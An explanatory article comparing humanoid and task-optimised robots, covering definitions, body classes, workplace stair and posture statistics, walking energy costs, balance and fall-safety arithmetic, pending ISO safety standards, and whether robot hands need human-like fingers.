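# Humanoid or task-optimised robots, and how the assumed body changes forecasts of robot capability

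## What counts as a humanoid robot, and what is the alternative?

Roboticists, investors and AI forecasters disagree about what bodies the machines that take over physical work will have. Some expect humanoid robots, which are roughly the shape and size of a person and could do one existing job after another. Others expect a mixture of arms, carts and vehicles, each with a body suited to its task. The assumed body matters because forecasters who require human legs, hands and stamina often arrive at a much later date than those who count any machine that does the job. If wheeled arms unload most of the world's lorries by 2035 but no walking robot can do it reliably, a forecaster who counts any machine would record the job as automated, but one who waits for humanoids would not.

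### The vocabulary

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) vocabulary *Robotics* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some autonomy that moves around, handles things or positions them. The definition does not specify a body shape. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) includes humanoids among its examples of robots, along with self-driving cars, drones, factory arms and remotely operated surgical instruments.

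A humanoid robot is roughly human-sized, with a torso and two arms. In the strict sense it also walks on two legs, like Atlas, from the American firm Boston Dynamics. A wheeled humanoid has the torso and arms but moves on wheels, like the Galbot S1, which the Chinese firm Galbot launched in January 2026 for heavy factory work. The S1's two arms can carry up to 50 kg, according to *具身智能的“形态之争”* (李, 2026), a Chinese article on the rise of wheeled models.

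Two studies disagree on whether to define "humanoid" by a fixed set of features. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, Keller and colleagues, 2025), written for a study group of the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, gathers data on more than 160 models, which average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight, but deliberately leaves the term undefined. It argues that requiring any single feature, such as legs or a head, would exclude too many machines, while accepting any human-like feature would exclude none. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a torso, a head or neck with sensors, two arms that can work together, two walking legs, and human-like hands that can shift an object within their grasp.

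In ordinary usage, "humanoid" has come to cover more kinds of robot. Heater (2025) observes in *How Human Does a Humanoid Robot Need to Look?*, written for an automation trade association, that the five-fingered hand was the first "essential" feature the industry stopped insisting on, and that legs look likely to be next. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects the word's meaning to broaden further in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*.

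A task-optimised robot has a body designed for one task or a narrow family of tasks. The Roomba vacuum cleaner, for example, is a disc low enough to slide under a sofa, and it has no arms because it can vacuum without them.

A mobile manipulator is one or more robot arms on a moving base, usually a wheeled one. The PUDU D7, from the Chinese firm Pudu, has two arms on such a base and lifts up to 14 kg. The term overlaps with "humanoid". Liu and colleagues call any human-sized wheeled robot with a torso and arms a "Mobile Manipulator", and Prather and Keller note that even a walking humanoid would count as one under the American standard for industrial mobile robots. A claim that mobile manipulators beat humanoids is therefore unclear unless it specifies the machines, because the same robot may count as both.

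A robot arm ends in an end effector, the device that acts on the work. ISO gives a gripper, a welding gun and a spray gun as examples. Some robots accept more than one kind. The GRW, a wheeled two-armed robot from the Chinese firm Fourier, can be fitted with pincers, suction cups or a jointed hand.

Degrees of freedom are the number of independent ways a robot's joints can move. A door hinge has one, while a wheeled robot from the Chinese firm Youibot has four in its waist alone. Extra degrees of freedom let a robot reach into awkward places but make its movements harder to plan. In an AIhub (2026) discussion, Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the example of picking up a block and putting it somewhere else. Planning this for a wheeled robot on a stable base can be done using positions, whereas planning it for a humanoid also involves forces, velocities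 and accelerations.

### Two separate scales

A general-purpose robot can do many different tasks without being rebuilt. Writers on robots very often conflate this ability with being humanoid, which is a matter of how a robot looks. Prather and Keller's report describes humanoids as general-purpose machines "by their nature". Brooks quotes the chief executive of Figure, an American humanoid maker, who offers a choice between millions of robot types for millions of tasks and a single humanoid for all of them. That choice leaves out general-purpose robots with other bodies and humanoids that do only one task.

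To see the two scales apart, it helps to have some measure of the body. Prather and Keller's report sketches two ladders that will serve. The manipulation ladder starts at 0 for a robot that cannot handle objects. A single arm with at least three degrees of freedom is at level 2, and level 4 means several arms whose reach overlaps, so that two of them can work on one object. The locomotion ladder starts at 0 for a robot fixed to the floor. A machine at level 1 stays upright with the power off, one at level 2 needs active control to balance, one at level 3 balances and also steps, and one at level 4 can grip its surroundings as it moves, for instance by holding a handrail. Applying those definitions to five familiar machines gives this:

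| Machine | Range of tasks | Manipulation | Locomotion | Likeness to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | One, until someone changes its tool and program | 2 | 0 | One arm, nothing else |
| Robot vacuum | One | 0 | 1 | None |
| Driverless car | One, under very varied conditions | 0 | 1 | None |
| Wheeled two-armed robot | Several now, many in principle | 4 | 1 | Close above the waist |
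| Walking humanoid | Few in paid work, many in principle | 4 | 3 | Close all over |

The ladders measure how hard a body is to control, which only roughly matches how human it is, so human likeness has a separate column. A robot dog also steps and balances, so it reaches level 3 for locomotion, and a four-armed climbing machine could reach the top of both ladders without looking human.

The welding arm is less specialised than the phrase "single-purpose robot" suggests, because much of its specialisation comes from its tool and software. ISO defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", and uses a separate term, robot system, for the arm together with its end effector, sensors and task program. An arm that welds today could spray paint next month if engineers fitted a spray gun and wrote a new program. The driverless car copes with a wide variety of traffic and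 weather, but it only drives, so skill at handling surprises does not by itself make a robot general-purpose.

Nicolas Heess of Google DeepMind, whom Heater quotes, expects general-purpose robots to come "in all shapes and sizes". Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes them as usually, though not always, humanoid. It also reports that Astra, an OpenAI language model not designed for physical work, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when someone connected it to a robotic arm. One painting is far from general-purpose labour, but the flexibility came from the software, and the body was only an arm. Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol who took part in the AIhub discussion, goes further and suggests that the general capability might belong to a group of many robots of different shapes, which together could cover what one person does.

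A robot with a roughly human body can also be used for only one job. Digit, a two-legged robot from the American firm Agility Robotics, went to work commercially with the clothing company Spanx, moving the plastic warehouse bins known as totes, according to The Robot Report.

The body still matters. A robot vacuum could not fold a shirt even with the best AI model in the world. A robot's body limits the tasks it could do, and its software and tools determine how many of those it can do in practice. The current disagreement is over how much of the human body a robot must copy to be capable of a wide range of tasks.

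### Four body classes

Liu and colleagues sort robots into four classes according to which parts of the human body plan they have. The last column lists well-known machines that fit each description.

| Class | Moves by | Stairs and uneven ground | Human size | Torso and arms | Dexterous hands | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Static (upper body) | Stays in place | No | Optional | Yes | Optional | Baxter |
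| M-Wheel (mobile manipulator) | Wheels | No | Yes | Yes | Optional | Galbot S1 |
| M-Biped (walking biped) | Legs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Digit |
| M-Full (full humanoid) | Legs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tesla's Optimus |

Only M-Full meets their definition of a humanoid. They treat the other three as partial versions, useful for finding out what each missing part contributes, and recommend that anyone reporting results from a partial version name its class and state how far the results apply to the full one. The same advice would help in news reports, where "a humanoid" doing a job may be any of the four.

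The word "humanoid" probably refers to a wheeled robot more often than readers assume. 李 cites an industry alliance's count of new humanoid models launched worldwide in the first half of 2026: 44 on wheels, 41 on two legs and 6 that combine wheels and legs or move in some other way. It was the first half-year in which wheeled launches outnumbered walking ones. Nearly half of these models would fail the strict definition simply because they have no legs. The count covers product announcements and does not show how many of each model were built or bought.

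A robot can also change class. Heater notes that the American firm Apptronik and several younger companies make the lower half of the body interchangeable. *Atlas on wheels makes the case for hybrid locomotion* (O'Shei, November 2026) summarises a trade-press report of a Boston Dynamics experiment in which an engineer replaced Atlas's feet with powered scooter wheels, using one adapter per ankle. The control software treated each wheel as an ankle joint that could keep turning. The experiment was a test of control methods and not a product, but it suggests that the difference between a walking humanoid and a wheeled one may become just an option the buyer selects.

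### From Unimate to Digit

The first commercial robots were arms. The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961* describes the museum's Unimate, which unloaded a die-casting press at the General Motors plant in Trenton, New Jersey. Arms with interchangeable end effectors have worked in factories ever since.

Humanoid robots came out of universities. Four laboratories at Waseda University in Tokyo began a joint project in 1970 and by 1973 had completed WABOT-1, the first full-scale humanoid robot. It could walk slowly on two legs, see in stereo, and recognise and produce speech. Waseda University's *WABOT* gives the long-term aim as a "personal robot" that resembled a person as much as possible, in contrast to industrial robots, which people valued as substitutes for labour. Honda started building walking machines in the late 1980s and unveiled ASIMO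 in 2000. Sony followed in 2003 with QRIO, a small humanoid that it never sold. Boston Dynamics introduced Atlas in 2013 after years of work on four-legged robots.

Few of these machines did paid work. The exceptions in Brooks's history are Baxter and Sawyer, two robots without legs that he counts as humanoids. His former company, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of them to factories around the world.

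In the 2020s many companies set out to sell humanoids as workers, among them Tesla, Figure, Agility and Apptronik. Prather and Keller count more than 120 developers by 2025 and credit the surge to small powerful computers, better batteries and AI. Biswas also credits a change in how robots learn to walk. Engineers used to design the balance controller by hand, but most now train one in simulation and transfer it to the robot. He saw the effect at RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, where humanoids began to fall less often and no longer needed people following them around. RoboCup had 55 humanoid teams in 2026, and from 2028 only humanoids will play soccer there. Prices also fell. Ludovic Righetti of New York University told the Hindustan Times that his laboratory paid about $1m for a humanoid in the mid-2000s and that an equivalent now costs around $50,000.

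### Who holds which position

Many of the people who argue in public about robot bodies work for companies that sell one of the options. The chief executive of Figure, which makes humanoids, wants a single humanoid for every task. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes Optimus, has said the robot could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. In Axios' *Robot industry split over that humanoid look*, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer at the robot maker Agility, defends the humanoid because it can shift its weight when it lifts something heavy. Investors have a stake too. The investment bank Morgan Stanley forecasts a $4.7 trillion market for humanoids over 25 years.

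The sceptics have products of their own to sell. Ali Raja of ABB and Michael Cicco of Fanuc America work for two of the big makers of industrial arms. Raja told Axios that he saw no "real practical applications" in which humanoids add much value, and Cicco called them over-engineered for most factory chores, which he said an arm on a wheeled base could do better. Brooks thinks it "pure fantasy" that humanoids will replace manual workers like for like within decades; he also discloses that his present company builds wheeled warehouse robots, and that investors have asked him why he bothers. *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race* (Popa, 2026) reports that Genesis AI presented its wheeled robot Eno as a direct challenge to the humanoid makers. The industry's federation takes a milder view in IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025), where its president expects humanoids to complement existing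 robots, not replace them.

A vendor's opinion of its own product is weak evidence either way. People who speak against their own interest, or who have a stake in both sides, deserve more weight. Biswas works on humanoids and helps run a competition that will soon drop every other kind of soccer robot, yet he says humanoids are "rarely the correct solution" for an application today. Fourier, which sells both walking and wheeled models, told 李 that wheels are cheaper and easier to deploy now, while legs have more potential for general use in the long run. Both judgements specify a time frame. Much of the dispute between Figure and Fanuc does not, and some of it may be about how soon humanoids will become practical, although the two sides argue as if it were about whether they ever will.

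## Does a world built for people require a robot with legs?

The most common argument for human-shaped robots is that workplaces are already designed for the human body. *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026), by RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, argues that employers already own factories, staircases, vehicles, tools and control panels made for people. A robot with an unfamiliar shape usually needs someone to alter the site first, which is slow and expensive. A humanoid could walk in and use the site as it is, so humanoids could reach many more sites in the same number of years.

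RethinkX accepts that a wheeled cart moves boxes more efficiently than legs do, that a fixed arm welds car frames better than any human-shaped machine could, and that wheels may already be cheaper in a flat, single-storey warehouse. It also limits its claim to the next decade or so, after which it thinks specialised bodies may make sense again for many uses. These concessions make the argument harder to refute. The claim is about how fast robots can spread through unaltered sites, so a critic cannot answer it by pointing to a job that wheels do better. The critic has to show that altering the site is often cheap, or that humanoids need alterations too.

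Some proponents set no such time limit. According to Brooks, the general plan at Figure and Tesla is to build robots that are "plug compatible" with people and take over existing jobs without any change to the work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, similarly wrote in 2023 that "true economic growth from AI happens when you don't need to design for robots", as quoted by UnHerd.

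The argument covers several parts of the body, and a robot can have some without the others. To get through a door, a robot must be narrow enough to fit and have an arm that can work the handle. It must also be able to reach shelves and control panels, and it needs some kind of hand to use a power drill. A wheeled humanoid can meet all these requirements. Legs matter for stairs, ladders, rough ground and vehicle pedals, though four-legged robot dogs can climb stairs too. RethinkX itself expects dog-shaped robots for security and mule-shaped ones for hauling to arrive soon after humanoids.

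### How many jobs involve stairs

In 2024, 19.6% of US civilian workers, or about 29 million people, had to climb ramps or stairs to do the essential tasks of their job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Civilian workers* profile for that year. The figure comes from the Bureau's Occupational Requirements Survey, which asks employers what each job demands of the person doing it. *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) reports that the survey's preliminary 2024 estimates draw on about 7,000 workplaces and represent 147.8 million workers.

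That average includes accountants and other desk workers, whose jobs do not need a robot body. The table covers groups that do more physical work. Its figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics profiles *Production occupations*, *Transportation and material moving occupations* and *Construction and extraction occupations*, and, for cleaning jobs, from a longer compilation by the bureau. "Low postures" means work such as stooping, crouching and kneeling. The production figures are for 2025 and the rest are for 2024. The bureau advises against comparing estimates from different years, so small differences between production and the other groups mean little.

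| Share of US workers whose job requires | Ramps or stairs | Low postures | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian workers | 19.6% | 56.1% | 26.7% |
| Production (factory work) | 20.3% | 67.5% | 13.9% |
| Transport and material moving | 29.4% | 86.5% | 59.9% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 35.1% | over 95% | 10.4% |
| All building and grounds cleaning | 44.5% | 96.8% | 32.2% |
| Construction and extraction | 53.1% | 90.7% | 58.4% |

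Ladders are harder for a robot than stairs because it has to grip as well as step. In 2017 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 18.7% of jobs required climbing ladders, ropes or scaffolds, including 99.5% of electricians' jobs, 96.6% of carpenters' and 88.1% of plumbers'. Adding the share of jobs that require climbing stairs gives about 38%, which is a rough upper limit on the share that require either kind of climbing, since many jobs must involve both.

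These figures overstate the need for legs in some respects. They count ramps with stairs, though a wheeled robot can drive up a ramp. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that they also exclude any adjustment an employer would make for a disabled worker, so a job can count as requiring stairs even if a wheelchair user could do it in a building with a lift. But the stairs figure covers only structures, so it leaves out kerbs, mud and rubble, and 35.7% of workers have to spend some time outdoors.

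A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how often people climb. A machine operator who goes upstairs once a shift counts the same as a builder who climbs all day. A firm buying robots could give nearly all of the operator's work to a wheeled machine and leave the trip upstairs to a person. But a forecast of when robots could do the operator's entire job would depend on when a machine can climb the stairs or the employer moves the upstairs work down.

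Low postures are a much more common requirement than stairs in every row of the table. Most physical jobs require bending and reaching near the floor, which a wheeled robot can do with a jointed waist or a torso that slides up and down.

Michael Cicco of Fanuc gave Axios a more general reply to the built-for-people argument. He said people have legs because they must cross an infinite variety of ground, whereas a factory has a finite number of tasks, even if that number is a million. Figure's chief executive treats the same huge number of tasks as a reason to build a humanoid. Cicco's reasoning works better for movement than for handling, because a factory has only a few kinds of floor but may contain a million different parts.

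The University of Waterloo's *RoboHub Manager interviewed about whether Robots should Look Like Humans* (2026) similarly reports that Brandon DeHart, who manages the university's RoboHub, and Evan Beard, who runs the robot company Standard Bots, favour wheeled or task-specific robots wherever the floor is flat and predictable. By its account, that includes almost all industrial and commercial spaces. This need not contradict the bureau's 20% for factory workers, because a factory can have two flat floors with a staircase between them, and a wheeled robot on each floor would never need the staircase.

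### Altering the site instead

Employers have long changed workplaces to suit machines. UnHerd reports that driverless forklifts at Coopers Brewery in Adelaide shelve boxes of beer by following planned paths. This kind of navigation relies on aids such as lasers or floor markers. The forklifts have no seat or steering wheel. Ocado, a British grocery delivery company, has gone much further and runs fulfilment centres around a grid where a "hive" of wheeled robots picks and packs orders.

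The forklifts also weaken the argument that a humanoid would be useful because it could sit in any cab and drive. Nearly 60% of transport workers have to drive, but a vehicle that can steer itself doesn't need a humanoid in the driver's seat.

Sometimes the goods can change to suit the robot without any change to the building. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and suction-cup end effectors developed together, until suction became the quickest way to pick up home-delivery parcels. The robot didn't need a human-like hand for this task because the packaging industry also adapted.

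In construction, where stairs and ladders are most common, some firms are moving some of the work off site. The British start-up Automated Architecture makes mobile "micro-factories" in which one large robotic arm builds timber panels for floors, walls and roofs near the building site. People still assemble the panels. Drones already survey and inspect roofs that someone would otherwise have to climb.

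Matvey Boguslavskiy, a hardware researcher whom UnHerd interviewed, expects the future economy to use robots of many shapes. UnHerd argues that if specialised machines prove vastly more efficient than people, the savings will justify a redesign. This seems right for places that repeat the same few operations thousands of times a day. It is much less convincing for plumbing, where the work moves from house to house, since nobody will rebuild a house around a robot that comes once a year. How far redesign spreads between those extremes depends largely on integration cost, which is what a buyer pays on top of the robot's price to make it work at a site.

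Clark predicts that bipedal robots will begin useful work alongside human tradespeople by April 2028. The figures for electricians and carpenters make the trades a sensible place to expect legs. Clark was more doubtful in 2025, when he wrote that an Amazon research paper on a specialised system for stowing items in warehouses should temper hopes of bipedal robots greatly advancing automation in the short term. He added that he would have to admit he was wrong if such robots arrived together with a generally capable AI.

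The history of Digit also suggests that demand for robots that can climb stairs has developed more slowly than the robots themselves. Demaitre (2019), in *Does AI need a humanoid form to interact with us?*, described Digit as a machine that might someday deliver packages up kerbs and stairs. Digit later found commercial work moving totes in a warehouse for Spanx, and even RethinkX concedes that wheels may be cheaper in warehouses.

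### The energy cost of walking

Engineers compare ways of moving by their cost of transport, which is the power a robot uses divided by its weight times its speed:

cost of transport = P / (m × g × v)

Here P is power in watts, m is mass in kilograms, g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared) and v is speed in metres per second. The units cancel, so the result can be used to compare machines of different sizes. A value of 0.1 means that moving the robot one metre along the floor takes a tenth of the energy needed to lift it one metre.

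A wheeled robot needs little energy to cover a given distance on a hard, flat floor. The axles carry its weight, so the motors only have to overcome friction and get the robot up to speed. A walking robot has to swing each leg forward and stop it again, and its body rises and falls a little with every step. If its knees stay bent, as they often do, the motors also have to hold up part of its weight the whole time.

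Suppose a wheeled robot and a walking robot each have a mass of 70 kg and travel at 1 metre per second, but the wheeled one draws 70 watts and the walking one draws 350. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Each robot weighs about 690 newtons, so their costs of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) are roughly 0.1 and 0.5. A one-kilowatt-hour battery would keep the wheeled robot moving for about 14 hours and the walking one for just under three.

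A comparison needs the power each robot draws at a steady speed. Advertised battery life and top speed are not enough, because the battery life may include long periods of standing and few robots spend a whole charge at top speed. Neither RethinkX nor Cicco gives a measured value, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The direction is much less so, because RethinkX concedes that wheels have the advantage even though this weakens its own case.

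Over an eight-hour shift, the walking robot in the example would use about 2.2 kilowatt-hours more than the wheeled one, which adds only around 35 cents at an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The bigger problem is that it would need more time to charge, spare batteries, or larger batteries that add weight. Cost of transport also leaves out the energy a robot uses while standing still, because the formula is undefined at zero speed. A robot on four wheels can stand without using its motors, while a humanoid usually needs power to stay upright. Production workers spend 83.3% of the workday on their feet, many of them presumably near one machine, so a humanoid that replaced them might use much of its battery standing still.

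Walking on legs can take little energy. Brooks points to mechanical walkers with no motor or battery that walk down a gentle slope, powered only by their descent. If the slope drops 3 cm for every metre walked, the cost of transport is 0.03. People save energy in a similar way, by swinging their legs loosely and storing energy in their tendons, especially the Achilles tendon, for the next step. Today's humanoids are much stiffer and rely on powerful electric motors. Early versions of Digit had fibreglass springs, but a commenter on Brooks's essay, who uses "we" when writing about the robot, says its motors and control software can now imitate that springiness. The commenter cites benefits for control and ease of construction but doesn't address energy use.

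### Balance and heavy loads

A robot is statically balanced if a vertical line through its centre of mass meets the floor inside the area marked out by its wheels or feet. A four-wheeled base is normally statically balanced, so it stays up with the power off. A dynamically balanced robot stays up through constant correction. It senses that it is starting to tip, then shifts its body, pushes against the floor or takes a step.

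Brooks believes most current humanoids balance using a version of the zero-moment point method, which is more than fifty years old. The controller uses force sensors in the soles to work out the point under the foot where the floor's push leaves no tendency to tip over. While that point stays well inside the sole, the foot remains flat on the ground. If the point drifts towards the edge, the motors move the body to bring it back. Companies say little about their methods, but Brooks thinks they have added reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to reduce falls.

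Four wheels keep a robot upright without active balancing, but Melonee Wise argues that a humanoid has the practical benefit of being able to shift its weight under a heavy load. She told Axios that an arm on a mobile base bends over like a "little teapot" and becomes very unstable.

Her point is easy to check with arithmetic. A robot begins to tip forward when the load's mass times its distance beyond the front edge of the base exceeds the robot's mass times the distance of its centre of mass behind that edge. If a 60 kg robot holds a 20 kg box 40 cm in front of its base, the box contributes 20 × 40 = 800 kg·cm, so the robot's centre of mass must be at least 800 ÷ 60 ≈ 13.3 cm behind the front edge.

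Suppose the robot stands on a wheeled base 50 cm long. When it is upright, its centre of mass is over the middle of the base, 25 cm behind the front edge, which gives 60 × 25 = 1,500 and a comfortable margin. But it has to bend forward to reach the box. If half its mass moves forward by 30 cm, its centre of mass moves forward by 15 cm, to only 10 cm behind the edge. That gives 60 × 10 = 600, and the robot tips over.

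The same robot could instead stand on feet 25 cm long. As it bent forward, it would push its hips back, the way a person does, and keep its centre of mass 15 cm behind its toes. That gives 900, so it could hold the box although its base is half as long. This calculation assumes slow movement. A quick lift would put more strain on either robot, but the humanoid could take a step to catch itself.

Wise is therefore right about a light, narrow base with a stiff body. But the robot in this example keeps from tipping over by shifting its weight, and a wheeled robot with enough waist joints could do the same by pushing its hips back. A simpler solution is to put 40 kg of batteries low in the middle of the base, which adds 40 × 25 = 1,000 and brings the bent-over robot to 1,600, twice what it needs. The wheeled Galbot S1 carries up to 50 kg, so heavy lifting does not require legs. A narrow balancing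 robot keeps an advantage in a tight aisle where a wide or heavy base would not fit.

### Why falls are dangerous

A balancing robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone, whereas a wheeled robot with a stable base stops. A button that cuts the power, the usual safety measure on an industrial machine, is therefore a hazard on a balancing robot.

A falling humanoid can also endanger people nearby before it reaches the floor. Brooks explains that when a humanoid starts to lose its balance, its motors put a lot of energy into its body to recover. The legs get rid of that energy by pushing against the ground if the recovery works, but if it fails, they may accelerate through the air and hit anything in their way. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot, and recalls being much too close to a Digit when it fell a few years ago.

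Small humanoids can give a misleading impression of safety, because the energy released in a fall grows with the fourth power of size. That energy is mass times gravity times the height through which the centre of mass drops. A robot twice as tall, wide and deep has eight times the mass, and its centre of mass drops twice as far, so its fall releases sixteen times as much energy. Brooks estimates that a robot twice the height of a small, fairly safe one involves only eight times as much energy, which matches the increase in mass but leaves out the longer drop.

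Brooks derives his eightfold increase in energy from Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. At the same acceleration, force does grow eightfold, but energy is force times distance, and the larger robot's parts move twice as far, so the energy grows sixteenfold. His figure would be correct for a limb that swings at the same speed in both robots, since kinetic energy at a given speed depends only on mass. He does say that the true factor could be more than eight, but his reason is that large robots need disproportionately thick legs.

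The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If its centre of mass starts halfway up and ends near the floor, a fall releases about 530 joules, roughly the same as dropping a 25 kg sack from a little over two metres. An exact half-size copy would weigh about 8 kg and release about 33 joules, a sixteenth as much. Real small robots are rarely scaled copies of large ones, so the difference between two actual products could be larger or smaller. A video of someone standing beside a knee-high or waist-high robot is still poor evidence that a full-size one is safe.

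### Fences and safety standards

Brooks does not expect regulators or certifiers to let humanoids work in areas shared with people until someone designs a much safer walking robot. The commenter who writes as "we" about Digit replied that it is accepted practice throughout robotics to keep a robot in a workcell, physically separated from people, so humanoids are nothing special for regulators in the short term. The commenter also described a 24-month roadmap to a robot that could safely leave the workcell in an industrial setting as "a conservative timeline". Brooks answered that all future timelines are conservative until they are not.

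The reply is a fair defence of selling Digit now, since industrial arms have worked behind barriers for decades and have been very useful. It is a weaker defence of the claim that a humanoid needs no changes to the site. An employer who buys a fenced humanoid has to find floor space, put up barriers and keep people out, although the shelves, totes and tools inside the fence can stay as they are. Brooks asks why an employer who has to keep people away anyway would not just install a special-purpose machine.

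Safety standards do not yet fully cover robots that balance actively. A proposal by ISO members for a new standard noted that such robots were already in use and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them. The standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill the gap. It applies to any industrial robot that relies on active control to stay upright, with any number of legs, wheels or arms, so a two-wheeled balancing robot would also have to meet it. The standard was a working draft in June 2025 and had become a committee draft by June 2026, meaning the responsible committee was reviewing it.

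Development of the standard began in July 2025 and is planned to take three years, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. That suggests publication around the middle of 2028, after a wider round of comments and votes within ISO. If the 24 months in the comment about Digit run from the exchange in autumn 2025, they end in autumn 2027, well before the standard is due. A company could sell a robot for work alongside people before then, but its customers and their insurers would have no finished international standard to judge it by.

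Even the finished standard will exclude many settings. The German standards body DIN lists exclusions for the European version of the project that include freezers, explosive atmospheres, nuclear sites, underground work and the handling of molten metal. Several of these are dangerous places where people would most like to send a robot. The standard is also limited to industrial environments. ISO's companion draft on other mobile robots defines these as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Under that definition, the standard would not cover a humanoid that climbs the stairs in a private home.

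## Does skilled handling of objects require a human-like hand?

Most working robots hold things with two flat jaws or a suction cup. Proponents of humanoids usually want robots to have jointed fingers, because they apply the argument that the world is built for people to hands as well.

### Three ways to hold an object

A parallel-jaw gripper has two fingers that stay parallel as they open and close. It dates from the mid-1960s and is still the dominant kind of robot hand, according to Brooks, who notes that the German supplier Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties. The jaws hold an object by friction. If each jaw presses with force N, and μ is the coefficient of friction between jaw and object, the most they can support is

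maximum weight = 2 × μ × N

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, two jaws that each press with 20 newtons can hold an object weighing 20 newtons, or about 2 kg. A harder squeeze holds more but may crush a tomato. The bigger limitation is that the jaws mostly can't reposition an object once they have gripped it. To turn a screwdriver round, the robot normally has to put it down and pick it up again, pass it to a second gripper, or push it against something.

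A suction cup seals against a surface while a pump or a jet of compressed air lowers the pressure inside. The surrounding air presses the object against the cup with a force equal to the pressure difference times the cup's area. A cup 4 cm across, with a pressure difference of half an atmosphere, can hold about 6 kg hanging straight down. Suction needs only one exposed face, so it can lift a box out of a tightly packed layer where jaws would not fit. But it fails on surfaces that leak air, such as netting, and it cannot squeeze a trigger.

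A jointed hand can wrap its fingers around an object, or pinch it between the fingertips and roll it into a new position. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, one of the most advanced, has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom, about as many as a human hand. The joints need motors or tendons, which add weight and can break. Brooks wrote in 2025 that no one had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

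Some designs have jointed fingers but fewer motors than joints. IEEE Spectrum's *Inexpensive, Durable Plastic Hands Let Robots Get a Grip* describes a hand whose fingers have an elastic joint that bends on contact, so each finger adapts to the object's shape. The control software does not need a description of that shape in advance.

### How many fingers a task needs

Simple end effectors have done well in open competition. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025) reports that a suction system won the Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest in handling warehouse goods. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, an American contest for disaster-response robots, 15 of the 25 teams used hands with three or four fingers and fewer motors than joints. No team used a human-like hand with a motor for every joint.

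The same review covers 125 papers on what robot hands have done. It finds that human-like design does not help with moving an object within the grasp, because simpler mechanisms are enough. A two-fingered hand with a single motor could control three of an object's six degrees of freedom, and some hands with three or four fingers and four motors could control all six. More complex hands tended to perform a wider range of tasks, but that may be partly because laboratories with elaborate hands try more things with them. The review also recorded only whether a hand had shown a skill, not how well it performed.

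The wrist may matter as much as the fingers. Fabisch and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did a standard test of hand function with some of their joints restrained. Removing two of the wrist's movements hurt performance about as much as removing 21 of the hand's, which left it able only to open and close. A simple two-jawed gripper might therefore do more than expected if it is mounted on a flexible wrist.

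A more direct test is to change the number of working joints in one hand and keep everything else the same. Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, did this with the ORCA, an open-source robot hand. They locked some of its joints to make four versions, from two fingers with 5 degrees of freedom to five fingers with 16. The same person drove every version through a motion-capture glove, usually making 20 attempts at each of 18 tasks. The score for a task was

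score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

Correctness is the share of the task completed, and speed is the average time six people took divided by the robot's time. A robot that completed three-quarters of the task in twice the average human time would score 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

All four versions could grasp every object in the grasping tasks. A third finger made grasps much more stable, but going from three fingers to five added little unless the fingers could also spread sideways. The four versions scored similarly on tasks involving scissors, a screw thread and pinching. Only some versions could use chopsticks or do two tasks that involved squeezing or working an object against the palm, mainly because these tasks needed the thumb or fingers to move sideways. Even the full hand could not reliably keep turning an object while holding it up. The objects were sized for human hands,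 which may have put the two-fingered version at a disadvantage.

Extra joints therefore help with certain tasks. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* suggests that in practice these might be handling long or thin objects, holding a wide range of weights very steadily, and using tools made for people.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks thinks today's humanoids won't become dexterous, and his argument is mainly about sensing. He notes that the hairless skin of the human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He also describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

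He then argues that machine learning has succeeded where engineers already knew how to capture the right signal. Speech recognition built on decades of telephone engineering that had established which parts of a sound a listener needs. Image recognition used cameras and a network structure inspired by the visual cortex. But nobody has developed a standard way to record, store and play back touch.

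Most training data for humanoids captures how people's hands look as they move, or how an operator moves a robot, with little or no information about force. Brooks concludes that more of this data will not help, because the learning system never receives the signal that makes people dexterous. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing, since they usually learn to turn each moment's sensor readings directly into an action, while people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch.

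The weakest part of the argument is the inference from what people use to what robots need. The woman with numb fingertips still lit the match, which suggests that for some tasks touch affects speed more than whether the task can be done at all. But the experiment doesn't show that a robot could learn the task without touch, because she could still feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice with normal touch.

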